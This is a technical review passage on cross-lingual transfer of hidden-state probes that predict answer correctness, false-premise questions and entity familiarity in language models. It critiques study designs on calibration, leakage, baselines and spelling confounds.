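| English | 0.16 (+0.03) | 0.17 (+0.01) | 0.22 (+0.09) | 0.24 (+0.05) |
| Spanish | 0.54 (+0.42) | 0.12 (−0.01) | 0.20 (+0.09) | 0.21 (+0.04) |
| Polish | 0.15 (+0.02) | 0.36 (+0.22) | 0.24 (+0.13) | 0.27 (+0.11) |
| Russian | 0.11 (0.00) | 0.35 (+0.22) | 0.16 (+0.05) | 0.42 (+0.28) |
| Japanese | 0.49 (+0.39) | 0.29 (+0.13) | 0.16 (+0.09) | 0.31 (+0.15) |

The largest error occurs in Spanish, the language closest to French, for Llama 3.1 on MKQA. On Global-MMLU, the same model and training language give an ECE of 0.12 in Spanish.

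The probe on the last question token ranks answers less well, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.73 in languages other than French. But its ECE stays between 0.11 and 0.26 and is never much higher than that of a probe trained in the target language. The better choice of token depends on whether the user needs a ranking or a probability.

### Linguistic distance

Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the six languages as the source. They conclude that discrimination generally falls as linguistic distance grows, that transfer is best between languages that share a branch and a script, and that calibration follows distance less closely. In contrast, *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions* (Jiang et al., 2022) found a possible link between calibration error and distance from English in earlier models.

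The French results fit the claim about discrimination only loosely. Averaged over models and data sets, the loss is 0.02 in Spanish, about 0.04 in English, Polish and Russian, and 0.085 in Japanese. But the Japanese average depends heavily on one value, the loss of 0.23 for Qwen3 on MKQA. Without that value, the average loss in Japanese is about the same as in English.

On the Japanese MKQA questions, whether a French or an English probe works better depends on the model. For Llama 3.1, the French probe has an AUROC of 0.77 and the English probe 0.64. For Qwen3, the French probe has an AUROC of 0.64 and the English probe 0.78. Distance between languages can't explain the reversal, because it is the same for both models. Something about how each model represents Japanese, or how each probe was fitted, must also matter.

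The judge agrees less with native speakers in Japanese, which may also make the French probe look worse than the Japanese one, because a probe trained on Japanese can learn to predict some of the judge's errors and a French probe cannot. On Global-MMLU, Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for French and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini for the other languages. The two judges agreed on 94.4 percent of Llama's answers in French, the only language checked.

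### Covariate shift and prior shift

Kyriakou and colleagues explain the different behavior of discrimination and calibration by two ways in which test data can differ from training data.

Under covariate shift, the inputs (here, hidden states) change while the relation between input and label stays the same. The French training data may include few examples in the region where Japanese hidden states lie, so the probe's boundary may be badly placed there. This shift should be larger between less similar languages, which is consistent with the broad decline in discrimination with language distance.

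Under prior shift, the share of correct answers changes, while correct answers look the same in both languages and so do wrong ones. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct in the source language and 15 percent in the target language. Write $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ for these shares. A confidence $p$ that is calibrated in the source language should become $p'$ in the target language, where

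$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

A confidence of 0.60 should therefore fall to 0.38. A probe that keeps outputting 0.60 is overconfident, but its ranking does not change. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transfers better between languages in which the model has similar accuracy, as expected under prior shift.

Prior shift can't be the whole explanation, though. If a probe is calibrated in the source language and only the share of correct answers changes, its ECE in the target language cannot exceed the difference between the two shares. The weighting described above makes these probes behave as if the source share were one half, so the limit is 0.5 when fewer than half of the target answers are correct. Llama's French probe exceeds this limit on Spanish MKQA, with an ECE of 0.54.

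A constant offset would explain that case better. Suppose Spanish hidden states differ from French ones mainly by a fixed vector $\delta$. Every score $z$ then changes by the same amount, $v^{\top}\delta$ (after averaging over layers), which moves all the probabilities up or down together without changing their ranking. This matches the Spanish result, where AUROC is only 0.04 below that of the Spanish probe. Such an offset is a change in the inputs, so covariate shift can also damage calibration while leaving discrimination almost intact. Kyriakou and colleagues kept the French rescaling for all languages because leftover differences in magnitude might carry information, but this would leave the offset in place. Subtracting each language's mean should remove it and needs no marked answers.

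### Comparison with the model's own token probabilities

Whether the probe is worth training depends on how well the alternatives perform. The simplest is length-normalized sequence likelihood, which needs no training data in any language. The comparison below shows its AUROC and the French probe's, each averaged over the five target languages.

| Model and data set | French probe | Sequence likelihood |
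|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MKQA | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3, MKQA | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, Global-MMLU | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Sequence likelihood ranks answers better than the probe in three of the four cases, but the probe is better calibrated. On MKQA with Qwen3, for example, the ECE in the target languages is between 0.54 and 0.62 for sequence likelihood and between 0.16 and 0.24 for the probe. This comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on thousands of marked French answers while the likelihoods are raw. A fairer test would fit Platt scaling to the likelihoods on the same French answers and then apply it to the other languages.

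P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, also has a low ECE, but apparently because it gives nearly every answer a probability close to zero. For Qwen3 on MKQA, its ECE is 0.26 in English and 0.13 in Japanese. These values and its Brier scores almost equal the model's accuracy in each language, as expected with probabilities that low. In Spanish its AUROC is 0.30, so it ranks answers worse than chance.

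The mass-mean probe is simpler than the trained probe. It requires no optimization and uses the direction from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of correct ones, here at a middle layer. On Japanese MKQA questions with Qwen3, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, against the trained French probe's weak 0.64. So the French data contained a direction that separates correct from wrong answers in Japanese, but the trained probe apparently didn't use it. On Global-MMLU, the mass-mean probe reached only 0.52 in Japanese, so it isn't a reliable replacement.

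### A probe for false premises

Xiao and colleagues study what they call the knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer and questions it cannot. In their example, a model is asked when Apple released its M6 chip, which did not exist at the time. The model explains this in English but invents a date in Indonesian.

Xiao and colleagues built three data sets. The first, FreshQAParallel, extends FreshQA, a set of English questions, some of which contain a false premise. Annotators wrote a counterpart with the opposite premise for each question, for instance by changing "Google" to "OpenAI" in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. The set has 1,200 questions per language. The second, SeaRefuse, covers five languages and contrasts questions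 about real entities with questions about invented ones. For part of it, they replaced a name in human-written questions with an invented name of the same type. The third, TrueFalseMultiLang, translates 6,085 true and false statements from English into seven languages.

The results concern whether a question is answerable in principle, since none of these labels marks whether the model's answer is correct. For example, the question of when OpenAI released ChatGPT is answerable, but a model can easily get the date wrong.

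For every layer and every language, Xiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the question's last token, then tested it on the other languages. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. The following matrix shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 7B at layer 19 of 28, which had the best average transfer. Rows are training languages and columns are test languages.

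| | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Khmer | Indonesian | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89 | 83 | 81 | 79 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Chinese | 83 | 88 | 81 | 80 | 77 | 83 | 82 |
| Vietnamese | 84 | 82 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 82 | 83 |
| Thai | 84 | 86 | 85 | 85 | 81 | 86 | 86 |
| Khmer | 80 | 77 | 78 | 77 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Indonesian | 85 | 84 | 79 | 77 | 72 | 85 | 84 |
| Malay | 84 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 74 | 86 | 86 |

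The probes average 85 percent when tested in the language they were trained in and 81 percent when tested in another language. At layer 3, where transfer is worst, these averages are 84 and 57 percent.

### The guessing rate and the direction of transfer

Accuracy depends on how common each label is, so these figures should be compared with the score from always guessing the more common label. At layer 3, the Khmer probe scores 74 to 76 percent in every language, including Khmer, and the Chinese probe scores 25 to 28 percent in every language except Chinese. The simplest explanation is that about three quarters of the questions have a true premise, the Khmer probe always chooses "true premise", and the Chinese probe nearly always chooses "false premise" outside Chinese. The percentages from Xiao and colleagues' separate test of the models' answers also support this split, because they are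 all consistent with 147 false-premise questions, about a quarter of the roughly 600 in the original FreshQA. Xiao and colleagues do not report the split, so the guessing rate of 75 percent is an inference.

If always choosing the more common label would be right 75 percent of the time, the results look weaker. The English probe's accuracy falls from 89 percent in English to 79 percent in Khmer, only four points above that baseline. The probes trained on the other six languages average 76 percent in Khmer, one point above it. AUROC would have avoided this problem, since random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the mix of labels.

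Xiao and colleagues conclude that probes transfer well from low-resource languages, which have little training text, to high-resource ones, but poorly in the other direction. They compare each probe's accuracy with its own accuracy in its training language. By this measure, a probe trained on English loses ten points when tested on Khmer, while one trained on Khmer loses one point when tested on English, although their accuracies after transfer are almost the same, at 79 and 80 percent. Kyriakou and colleagues instead compare each transferred probe with one trained on the target language, and this baseline reverses the apparent asymmetry. By that standard, English to Khmer loses only two points, because the Khmer probe reaches just 81 percent on Khmer, while Khmer to English loses nine.

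Xiao and colleagues also cite the Khmer probe's consistency across layers and languages as evidence for their view, but at layer 3 the probe is probably consistent only because it always gives the same answer. The Thai probe is more convincing evidence, because at layer 19 it scores between 81 and 86 percent in the other six languages, about as well as in Thai.

There is more direct evidence of asymmetry in how the facts themselves transfer. *LiveCLKTBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can use knowledge from one language in another, found that success depends strongly on linguistic distance and often differs between the two directions. A model may therefore be able to answer a question in the first language but not its translation in the second, which changes the correct label for a correctness probe but not for a false-premise probe.

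### Mean shifting

If languages differ mostly by a fixed offset, removing the offset should improve transfer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a method called mean shifting:

1. Run a set of questions in the source language through the model and average their hidden states at the chosen layer, which gives $\mu_s$.
2. Do the same in the target language, which gives $\mu_t$.
3. Add the difference $\mu_s - \mu_t$ to the hidden state of each target-language test question, and apply the source-language probe.

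The method needs no labels in the target language, and the two sets of questions don't have to be translations of each other. Xiao and colleagues compared using about 480 parallel questions with using about 7,000 unrelated questions per language, in English, Thai and Chinese.

| Average accuracy (%) | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 53.1 | 66.3 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
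| Shift from parallel questions | 75.6 | 78.9 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Shift from unrelated questions | 72.0 | 77.9 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

The large gains come in early layers, and they mostly bring accuracy up to the presumed guessing rate of 75 percent. In the later layers, which someone would use in practice, the gain is about one point or less. The low scores in early layers therefore seem to come largely from an offset that pushes every question to one side of the boundary. Correcting this offset takes little computation and may improve calibration more than accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure calibration.

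### Linear projection

The second method, linear projection, allows rotation and stretching as well as an offset. It needs the same questions in both languages. Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ be matrices whose rows are the hidden states of those questions in the source and target languages. The method looks for the matrix $W$ that best maps one to the other:

$$W = \arg\min_{W}\,\lVert X_s - X_t W\rVert_F^2 = X_t^{+}X_s,$$

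where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $X_t^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives a solution even when there are fewer questions than dimensions. Xiao and colleagues then multiply the hidden state of each new target-language question by $W$ and apply the source-language probe. A few hundred parallel questions were enough. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, projection nearly closed the gap to probes trained on the target language.

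Xiao and colleagues call the method training-free, and it does leave the language model unchanged. But for a new target-language question with hidden state $x$ (written as a row), the probe's score after projection is

$$xWv + b = x\,X_t^{+}(X_s v) + b.$$

The vector $X_s v$ contains the source probe's scores for the parallel questions, apart from the constant $b$. Multiplying it by $X_t^{+}$ gives the least-squares solution for predicting those scores from the target-language hidden states. Projecting and then applying the source probe is therefore the same as fitting a new linear probe in the target language, with the source probe's scores as labels. Xiao and colleagues compute $W$ from the training questions, so these scores largely reproduce the true labels. As expected, the result performs almost as well as a probe trained on the target language, since the two are practically the same.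 The method is still useful because translating 480 labelled questions is often easier than labelling new ones. However, its success is much weaker evidence that two languages share a signal than successful transfer without projection.

Probes trained on Khmer and Lao did better on other languages, after projection, than on their own. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization and suggest that projecting English into the Khmer space filters out irrelevant detail. As evidence, they report that the projection reduced the number of dimensions needed to cover 95 percent of the variance in English from 116 to 87. The same identity suggests a simpler explanation. A Khmer probe applied to projected English is in effect an English probe that approximates the Khmer probe's scores, and it can do better than the Khmer probe does on Khmer simply because the English hidden states separate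 the two kinds of question better.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best result in Khmer (88.2 percent) came from a probe trained in Malay, after projection, and the best in Thai (88.3 percent) came from one trained in Chinese. Each result is the highest from many combinations of layer and source language, so the real advantage over a probe trained in the test language is probably smaller.

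### Shared middle layers

Both studies find that the signal transfers best from the middle layers or somewhat above them. Xiao and colleagues saw transfer peak in the middle layers of Llama and the middle-to-upper layers of Qwen, then decline toward the output. They say this supports Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that a model first processes the input in the language it was written in, then works in a shared space close to English or another dominant language, and finally returns to the original language. The results fit that hypothesis, but a probe that works in several languages shows only that the same direction is useful in all of them, which could be true even if the model doesn't work in English.

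Kyriakou and colleagues tested the role of the layers more directly. Their probes on the last answer token learned to give middle layers more weight than early ones, and the pattern of weights was similar whichever language the probes were trained on. They then disabled three neighboring layers at a time by setting the layers' weights to zero or swapping their contributions between questions. Disabling middle layers made the probe worse, but disabling late layers sometimes improved it in new languages, probably because the probe had picked up features specific to French.

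A probe with equal weights for all layers performed about as well as the one with learned weights. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so neighboring layers contain much of the same information, and a probe can recover the signal from a plain average. But when Kyriakou and colleagues disabled layers in the equal-weight version, the same middle layers mattered, with very similar AUROC profiles, so the pattern doesn't depend on the learned weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the best-calibrated layers outside English were in the later part of the model, before the last layer. Results from three different methods therefore indicate that the final layers are a poor place to look for a signal common to all languages.

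### Repeated questions and translated instructions

With translated data sets, the same question can appear in the training set in one language and in the test set in another. An easy question tends to be easy in several languages, so a probe that has partly memorized the French questions would have an advantage on their Polish translations. Memorization is possible here because the vector $v$ has 4,096 entries and the French training set from MKQA has about 3,650 questions, although the training penalizes large weights.

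Kyriakou and colleagues write that they stratified the splits to prevent leakage. They describe keeping the proportion of correct answers equal in each part, but don't say whether all translations of a question went into the same part. If they split each language independently, about 70 percent of the Polish test questions would appear in French in the French probe's training set. The Polish probe would have no such advantage, so the comparison would favor the French probe. Leakage could then be one reason why, for Llama 3.1, the French probe on the last question token beats the target language's own probe in six of ten comparisons. Noise in the training labels could be another.

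Xiao and colleagues compute their alignments from training questions and apply them to test questions. In their analysis of dimensions, they keep each question and its counterpart with the opposite premise in the same data split. For the transfer matrix, they do not state whether an English training question can reappear in Khmer in the test set. SeaRefuse would largely avoid this overlap because its questions come from separate sources in each language. However, they report only one accuracy per language for it, between 93 and 98 percent, which does not show how well a probe transfers between particular languages.

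In the first study, Kyriakou and colleagues wrote system prompts in each of the six languages, with only one version of each prompt per language. The prompts ask, for example, for an answer of one to ten words or for a date only. On MKQA, the prompt also depends on the type of answer, with separate prompts for names and phrases, dates, numbers, and numbers with units. If models get dates wrong more often than names, part of a probe's AUROC could come from recognizing the type of prompt, and this cue would remain after translation. Computing AUROC separately for each type would show how much the cue contributes.

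Xiao and colleagues describe no separate instruction, and their probe uses the last token of the question, so only the question's wording changes. That wording may still help the probe within each language. At layer 3, where a model has done little processing, the Chinese probe already classifies 91 percent of Chinese questions correctly, more than at layer 19. This suggests that a question's phrasing or topic often indicates whether its premise is false. A faithful translation would preserve part of that cue. Such cues are less useful in the version of FreshQA with paired premises, since each pair shares a topic, and Xiao and colleagues report that this version is much harder.

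Both studies show that a probe trained in one language can be useful in another, and the untouched middle-layer results are especially hard to explain without some shared signal. But a translated question keeps its topic, its difficulty and usually the people and places it mentions, and each question has only one wording per language. Good transfer could depend on any of these. Separating their effects requires several wordings within each language and test questions about entities that are absent from the probe's training questions in every language.

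## The same names asked about in Polish and English, then names the probe has not seen

A probe may do well on translated questions only because its training data included the same people and places. Brzezinka's experiment with Polish and English questions helps measure this effect because it includes two versions of the transfer test. One used the same names in both languages, and the other tested the probe on names that were not in its training data in either language.

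### The names and the switch of language

The data set covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 well-known names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones, for 504 in all. The well-known names include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the poet Adam Mickiewicz, the composer Fryderyk Chopin and the city of Warszawa. The obscure ones belong to lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor authors and performers. Brzezinka made the invented names sound Polish, like "Roman Lewandowicz", and kept them about as long as the well-known names in the same domain. Brzezinka also checked them against real people and places, though not exhaustively. A chance match with an obscure person would do little harm, because the models would not know that person either.

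The Bielik preprint used these names only in Polish questions. For the cross-language test, Brzezinka also put the unchanged names into English question stems and tested the four Bielik models and two Gemma-4 models, E4B and 12B, which do not specialize in Polish. Brzezinka trained each probe on prompts in one language, chose its layer using only results in that language, and applied it unchanged to prompts in the other.

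Fixing the layer this way avoids inflating the score by picking the best of 32 to 60 layers. In the Bielik preprint, that search put the chance threshold at 0.72–0.74. With a fixed layer, a probe with no signal would exceed an AUROC of about 0.60 once in twenty tests on 84 names.

Retention was 96 to 101 percent for separating well-known names from invented ones, and 92 to 100 percent for separating them from obscure ones. Brzezinka advises against interpreting AUROC differences below about 0.05 because each domain has so few names. Most of these losses are therefore indistinguishable from noise.

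### How reused names raise the score

In this test, the probe trains on "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski?" with the label "well-known" and then scores "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", which has the same correct label. It can get this right by using something that all familiar names have in common or activation patterns specific to Lewandowski's name.

A simplified model shows how far name-specific patterns alone can go. Write the hidden state for name $i$ in language $\ell$ as

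$$h_{i,\ell} = y_i f + e_i + s_\ell.$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a well-known name and −1 for an invented one, $f$ is the pattern that distinguishes familiar names in general, $e_i$ is what is specific to name $i$, and $s_\ell$ is the effect of the question stem. Suppose $f$ is zero, so there is no general familiarity signal. The hidden states have far more dimensions than there are names, so training can still almost always find a vector $v$ for which $v^{\top}e_i$ is higher for every well-known name than for any invented one.

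When the question changes from Polish to English, every name's score shifts by the same amount, $v^{\top}(s_{\text{EN}}-s_{\text{PL}})$. The ranking stays perfect, so the cross-language AUROC is 1. For names outside the training set, $v^{\top}e_i$ is unrelated to the label, so AUROC is 0.5. If the within-language AUROC came from cross-validation, which scores each name with a probe that did not train on it, it would also be 0.5. Retention would then be 200 percent, even though the probe had learned nothing about familiarity.

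A real change of stem probably also alters how a model represents the name, which would make the effect smaller. Bielik's results rule out the extreme case, because its probes separate unseen names in Polish with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more, so memorizing names could barely improve them. Memorization could improve the Gemma-4 probes more, since their within-language AUROC in Polish averages 0.85 for E4B and 0.91 for 12B across the four domains.

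*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how large an effect shared entities can have on correctness probes. The researchers used ScientistQA, which contains several questions about the same person, and trained a small neural network on hidden states to predict whether an answer was right. They compared splitting the data by person, which kept all the questions about someone together, with assigning each question at random. The table shows the network's AUROC for the questions whose facts the language model appeared to know and for the full set.

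| Model | Questions | Split by person | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Known facts | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama | All | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral | Known facts | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | All | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Known facts | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen | All | 0.565 | 0.783 |

The random split raised the network's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.22, but raised that of Tong and colleagues' own method by only 0.01 to 0.05. Their method removes words from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers shifts. The difference in gains suggests that the network had partly learned to recognize individual scientists. The size of this effect is less certain, because the two tests also differ in how they hold out data, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The text beside their table also gives 0.730 rather than 0.765 for Llama under the split by person.

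Kyriakou and colleagues found an average loss of about 0.05 between languages. If translations of the same question were on both sides of their split, an effect half as large as the one in ScientistQA would be enough to hide a loss of that size.

Overlap can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a data set in which each example has two versions with opposite labels. After a random split, many test examples were near-copies of training examples with the opposite label, and the probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.24, well below chance. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The leaky split also made held-out accuracy useless for choosing a layer. In Brzezinka's test, the Polish and English questions about a name have the same label, so overlap should raise the score.

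### Names the probe has not seen

To remove the overlap, Brzezinka divided the names into five groups, trained the probe on four of them in one language and tested it on the fifth in the other. Brzezinka repeated this for every group, both from Polish to English and from English to Polish. For a comparison of 84 names, each probe trains on about 67 names and ranks the other 17.

Bielik retained 98 to 100 percent of its within-language AUROC, while Gemma-4 retained only 74 to 93 percent.

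So reused names were not the reason for the good transfer in Bielik. In other tests in the Bielik preprint, a probe trained on one group of people, such as athletes, and tested on another, such as musicians, had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.998. These tests were all in Polish, but they support the same conclusion because the training and test sets shared no names or professions.

For Gemma-4, the first test masked a substantial loss. If the earlier Polish averages apply, its within-language AUROC was low enough that perfect recognition of reused names would have put retention at about 110 to 118 percent, but retention was at most 101 percent. A likely explanation is that the change of stem already hurt the Gemma-4 probes in the first test, and the advantage of reused names made up for it.

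The test on unseen names also isolates the effect of the question stem better. If the within-language score comes from cross-validation, as in the Bielik preprint, both scores in the ratio are for names new to the probe, and the probes have similar amounts of training data, so the main difference is the stem. In the test with reused names, the stem changes but the probe has already seen the names, and these two effects can cancel out.

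Even this split leaves some overlap, because different people share first names and parts of surnames. A probe trained on one Adam may treat another Adam differently, in either language. Grouping names that share a part would remove this overlap, but with 42 names per category, the groups might be very uneven.

The preprint is inconsistent about the second test. Its discussion still says that transfer to unseen entities remains to be tested, but its results section reports the test and its limitations list summarizes the outcome. The abstract gives only the 96 to 101 percent from the test with reused names. Brzezinka most likely added the second test late and did not update the rest of the text. Because this is a single-author preprint, an independent rerun would be valuable, and the public code and data make one possible.

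### Why 74 percent retention is a large loss

Retention of 74 percent sounds as if about three quarters of the signal survived, but only the part of the AUROC above the guessing level of 0.5 counts as signal. If the within-language AUROC is $A$ and retention is $R$, the share of the above-chance part that survives is

$$\frac{RA - 0.5}{A - 0.5}.$$

If the within-language AUROC is 0.95, for example, 74 percent retention gives a cross-language AUROC of 0.70. The distance from chance falls from 0.45 to 0.20, so only about 45 percent of it remains. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, including Gemma-4's average Polish scores of 0.85 and 0.91 from the Bielik preprint.

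| Within-language AUROC | Retention | Cross-language AUROC | Above-chance share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.97 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.88 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 0.70 | 45% |
| 0.91 | 74% | 0.67 | 42% |
| 0.85 | 93% | 0.79 | 83% |
| 0.85 | 74% | 0.63 | 37% |

The correction hardly matters for Bielik, but for Gemma-4 it determines whether the signal loss is moderate or, in the worst case, more than half. At the better end of Gemma-4's range, most of the signal remains.

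Retention also makes weak probes look more robust than strong ones. A probe whose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.5, which is chance, has a retention of 53 percent, while one that falls from 0.68 to chance has a retention of 74 percent. This could matter for Gemma-4, whose signal is much weaker for some kinds of name than for others. If its lowest retention came from a case where the within-language AUROC was near 0.68, the signal would have disappeared after the switch in language. The raw cross-language AUROC for each model, domain and direction would show whether this happened.

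The Bielik preprint reports AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger, and this convention can also hide a failure. It makes sense for a statistic that may be either higher or lower for familiar names, but a probe carried to a new language should still rank names in the same direction. A probe that ranks invented names above well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.35, would be reported as 0.65. If the cross-language test uses this convention too, Gemma-4's lower scores could include some reversed rankings. Bielik's scores are too close to 1 for this to be a realistic concern.

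### Whether unfamiliar names explain Gemma-4's results

Gemma-4's weaker results could be due to trouble with Polish questions or to not recognizing many of the Polish names. Brzezinka argues that the names are the cause, because English question stems did not improve the separation of well-known from invented names.

There is good evidence that Gemma-4 knows fewer of these names. Brzezinka chose the well-known names for Bielik, and under the strict judge Gemma-4 E4B gave consistently correct answers for only 3 of the 42 well-known athletes, and Gemma-4 12B for only 7. Gemma-4's signal is also weakest for the kinds of names whose fame is most local. A statistic computed directly from its activations separates well-known from invented cities and writers with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00, but athletes and musicians with only 0.66 to 0.87. With the later and larger data set, Brzezinka also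 found that Gemma-4's probe scores hardly rise with popularity among real Polish entities.

Unrecognized names can lower AUROC by themselves. Suppose that a share $q$ of the "well-known" names is no more familiar to the model than the invented ones, and that the probe otherwise works perfectly. The unrecognized names then rank at random against the invented ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 0.5 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

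If E4B failed to recognize 30 percent of the well-known names, its AUROC would be 0.85, which is its average in Polish. For 12B, with an AUROC of 0.91, the share would be 18 percent. Both shares are believable for a list of Polish celebrities and models that do not specialize in Polish.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examined how well models answer questions in Persian using facts learned from English text. Accuracy depended on how often the subject appeared in the English training text, and learning directly from Persian text added another 24 percentage points. The paper measured accuracy rather than a familiarity signal, but its results also support the idea that transfer is poor for entities a model has rarely seen.

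The evidence from the English stems is weaker than it looks. An English question with a Polish name in it is an unusual mixture, which could offset any benefit from the English wording. Recognizing a name may also require very little understanding of the question, in which case English stems would make no difference even for a model that had serious trouble with Polish sentences.

Unfamiliar names explain a low AUROC within each language, but Gemma-4's retention of 74 to 93 percent needs a further cause. Retention is the cross-language AUROC divided by the within-language AUROC. A model that fails to recognize 30 percent of the names should fail to recognize them after either stem, so both scores would be about equally low and retention would stay near 100 percent.

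A weak signal may produce a less reliable probe. When many of the names labelled "well-known" are unfamiliar to the model, the probe can fit those labels only through incidental patterns in the training prompts, some of which may depend on the question stem. Results within Polish fit this explanation. When Brzezinka trained Gemma-4 probes on one domain and tested them on another, the average AUROC was only 0.74 for E4B and 0.77 for 12B, so these probes also lost much of their signal without any change of language. Cities use a different question stem, which complicates the comparison, but Brzezinka attributes the weak transfer mainly to the weak signal for people.

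A simpler probe might lose less. For Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka also computed the difference between the average hidden state of well-known athletes and that of obscure and invented ones. This direction separated new athletes with an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the original athletes, again in Polish only, so it evidently depends very little on which names are used to compute it. Testing it on unseen names in English would help show whether the loss comes from an overfitted probe or from a signal that changes with the stem.

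Another useful test would be to calculate retention separately for cities and writers in Gemma-4, which separates those names almost as well as Bielik does. If unfamiliar names cause the problem, retention for these two categories should be close to 100 percent. If it is still low, the wording or language of the question must have its own effect.

### Length, spelling and real names

A probe could also separate well-known from invented names by their form, without any information about whether they appeared in the model's training data. This is a particular concern here because the names are the same in both languages. A classifier given only the name would score it identically in Polish and English questions, so its retention would be exactly 100 percent. It would also work on names outside its training set if invented names were similar in form. High retention on such names is therefore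 not enough to show that a familiarity signal transfers. The AUROC must also be higher than the form of the names can explain.

Length is the easiest feature to check. For athletes, the table below compares the AUROC of token count alone with that of Bielik's probe in Polish. Tokens are counted with the tokenizers of the two smaller and the two larger Bielik models.

| Comparison | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models | Probe |
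|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known vs invented | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Well-known vs obscure | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Obscure vs invented | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.82–0.91 |

The number of tokens in a name explains little of the probe's success. A low count can itself be a sign that a name is common in text, because tokenizers usually give frequent strings their own tokens, so token count is not purely a confound. The names of a few major Polish cities are single tokens, and Brzezinka could not invent single-token names to match them.

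Spelling is a stronger cue than length or token count. Brzezinka later built a larger data set, with 1,440 Polish entities and additional invented names, and trained classifiers on the names alone to separate real from invented ones. The best classifier used short character sequences and reached an AUROC of 0.786, while length and token count reached at most 0.61. On the same comparison, the probes reached 0.934 for Bielik-11B, 0.903 for PLLuM-12B (another Polish model), 0.871 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.859 for Qwen3-14B.

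The probes clearly beat the spelling classifier, but its margin above 0.5 is still between two thirds and four fifths of theirs. Its score of 0.786 is the best among the classifiers Brzezinka tried. Brzezinka calls this a ceiling for this kind of cue, but a better model of Polish names might score higher. The 0.786 is also well above the 0.63 to 0.70 that Gemma-4's lowest retention implies for unseen names. The two figures come from different data sets, and a spelling classifier trained on 67 names would probably score below 0.786. Still, at the low end of its range, the transferred Gemma-4 probe may be detecting little more than spelling.

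Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, applied a similar control to correctness probes. They trained a classifier on a small text encoder's output for each question to predict whether a different model, LLaMA-3-8B, would answer correctly. The encoder, which has 22.7 million parameters, contains no information about LLaMA's knowledge, yet the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six data sets. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states.

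When Seo and colleagues separated the ParaRel topics so that none appeared in both training and test data, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70, but the probe's lead grew from 6 to 13 points. They treat this lead as a measure of what the probe learns from the model itself. That is only approximate, because AUROC values are not additive, but a text-only baseline is a useful check on any probe. In a cross-language study, it would show how much of the retained signal comes from the questions or names themselves.

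Comparing only real names avoids the odd features of invented ones. Bielik's probe separates well-known from obscure athletes almost perfectly, as the table shows, and retention between Polish and English was 92 to 100 percent when the names stayed the same. This is the best evidence against the probe relying on invented spellings. The probe could still be using other differences in form between famous and obscure names, and reusing names could have raised the score. A more demanding test would use only real names and test the probe on ones it has not seen.

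Brzezinka also reduced the influence of spelling by reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt rather than at the end of the name. Separation was slightly better at the name, but rarity alone is more likely to produce unusual activations there. The model processes several more tokens before the end of the prompt, which makes the test more conservative, although information about spelling can still reach that position.

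### Polish names in English questions

Every name keeps its Polish form, so the experiment tests whether a model recognizes the same string of letters after a different stem. Bielik clearly does. The experiment does not test the harder question of whether the signal would survive a change in the name itself. Kyriakou and colleagues' Japanese questions, for example, usually write a foreign name in another script, so the model must recognize different tokens.

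Translating the Polish names into English would only partly solve the problem. Warszawa has a common English form, Warsaw, but small villages usually have none, and invented towns never do. A translated place name would therefore be a sign of fame, and a probe could learn to detect English spellings. Most personal names would not change at all. A language with another script, such as Ukrainian or Japanese, would work better because every name, famous or not, would have to be written differently.

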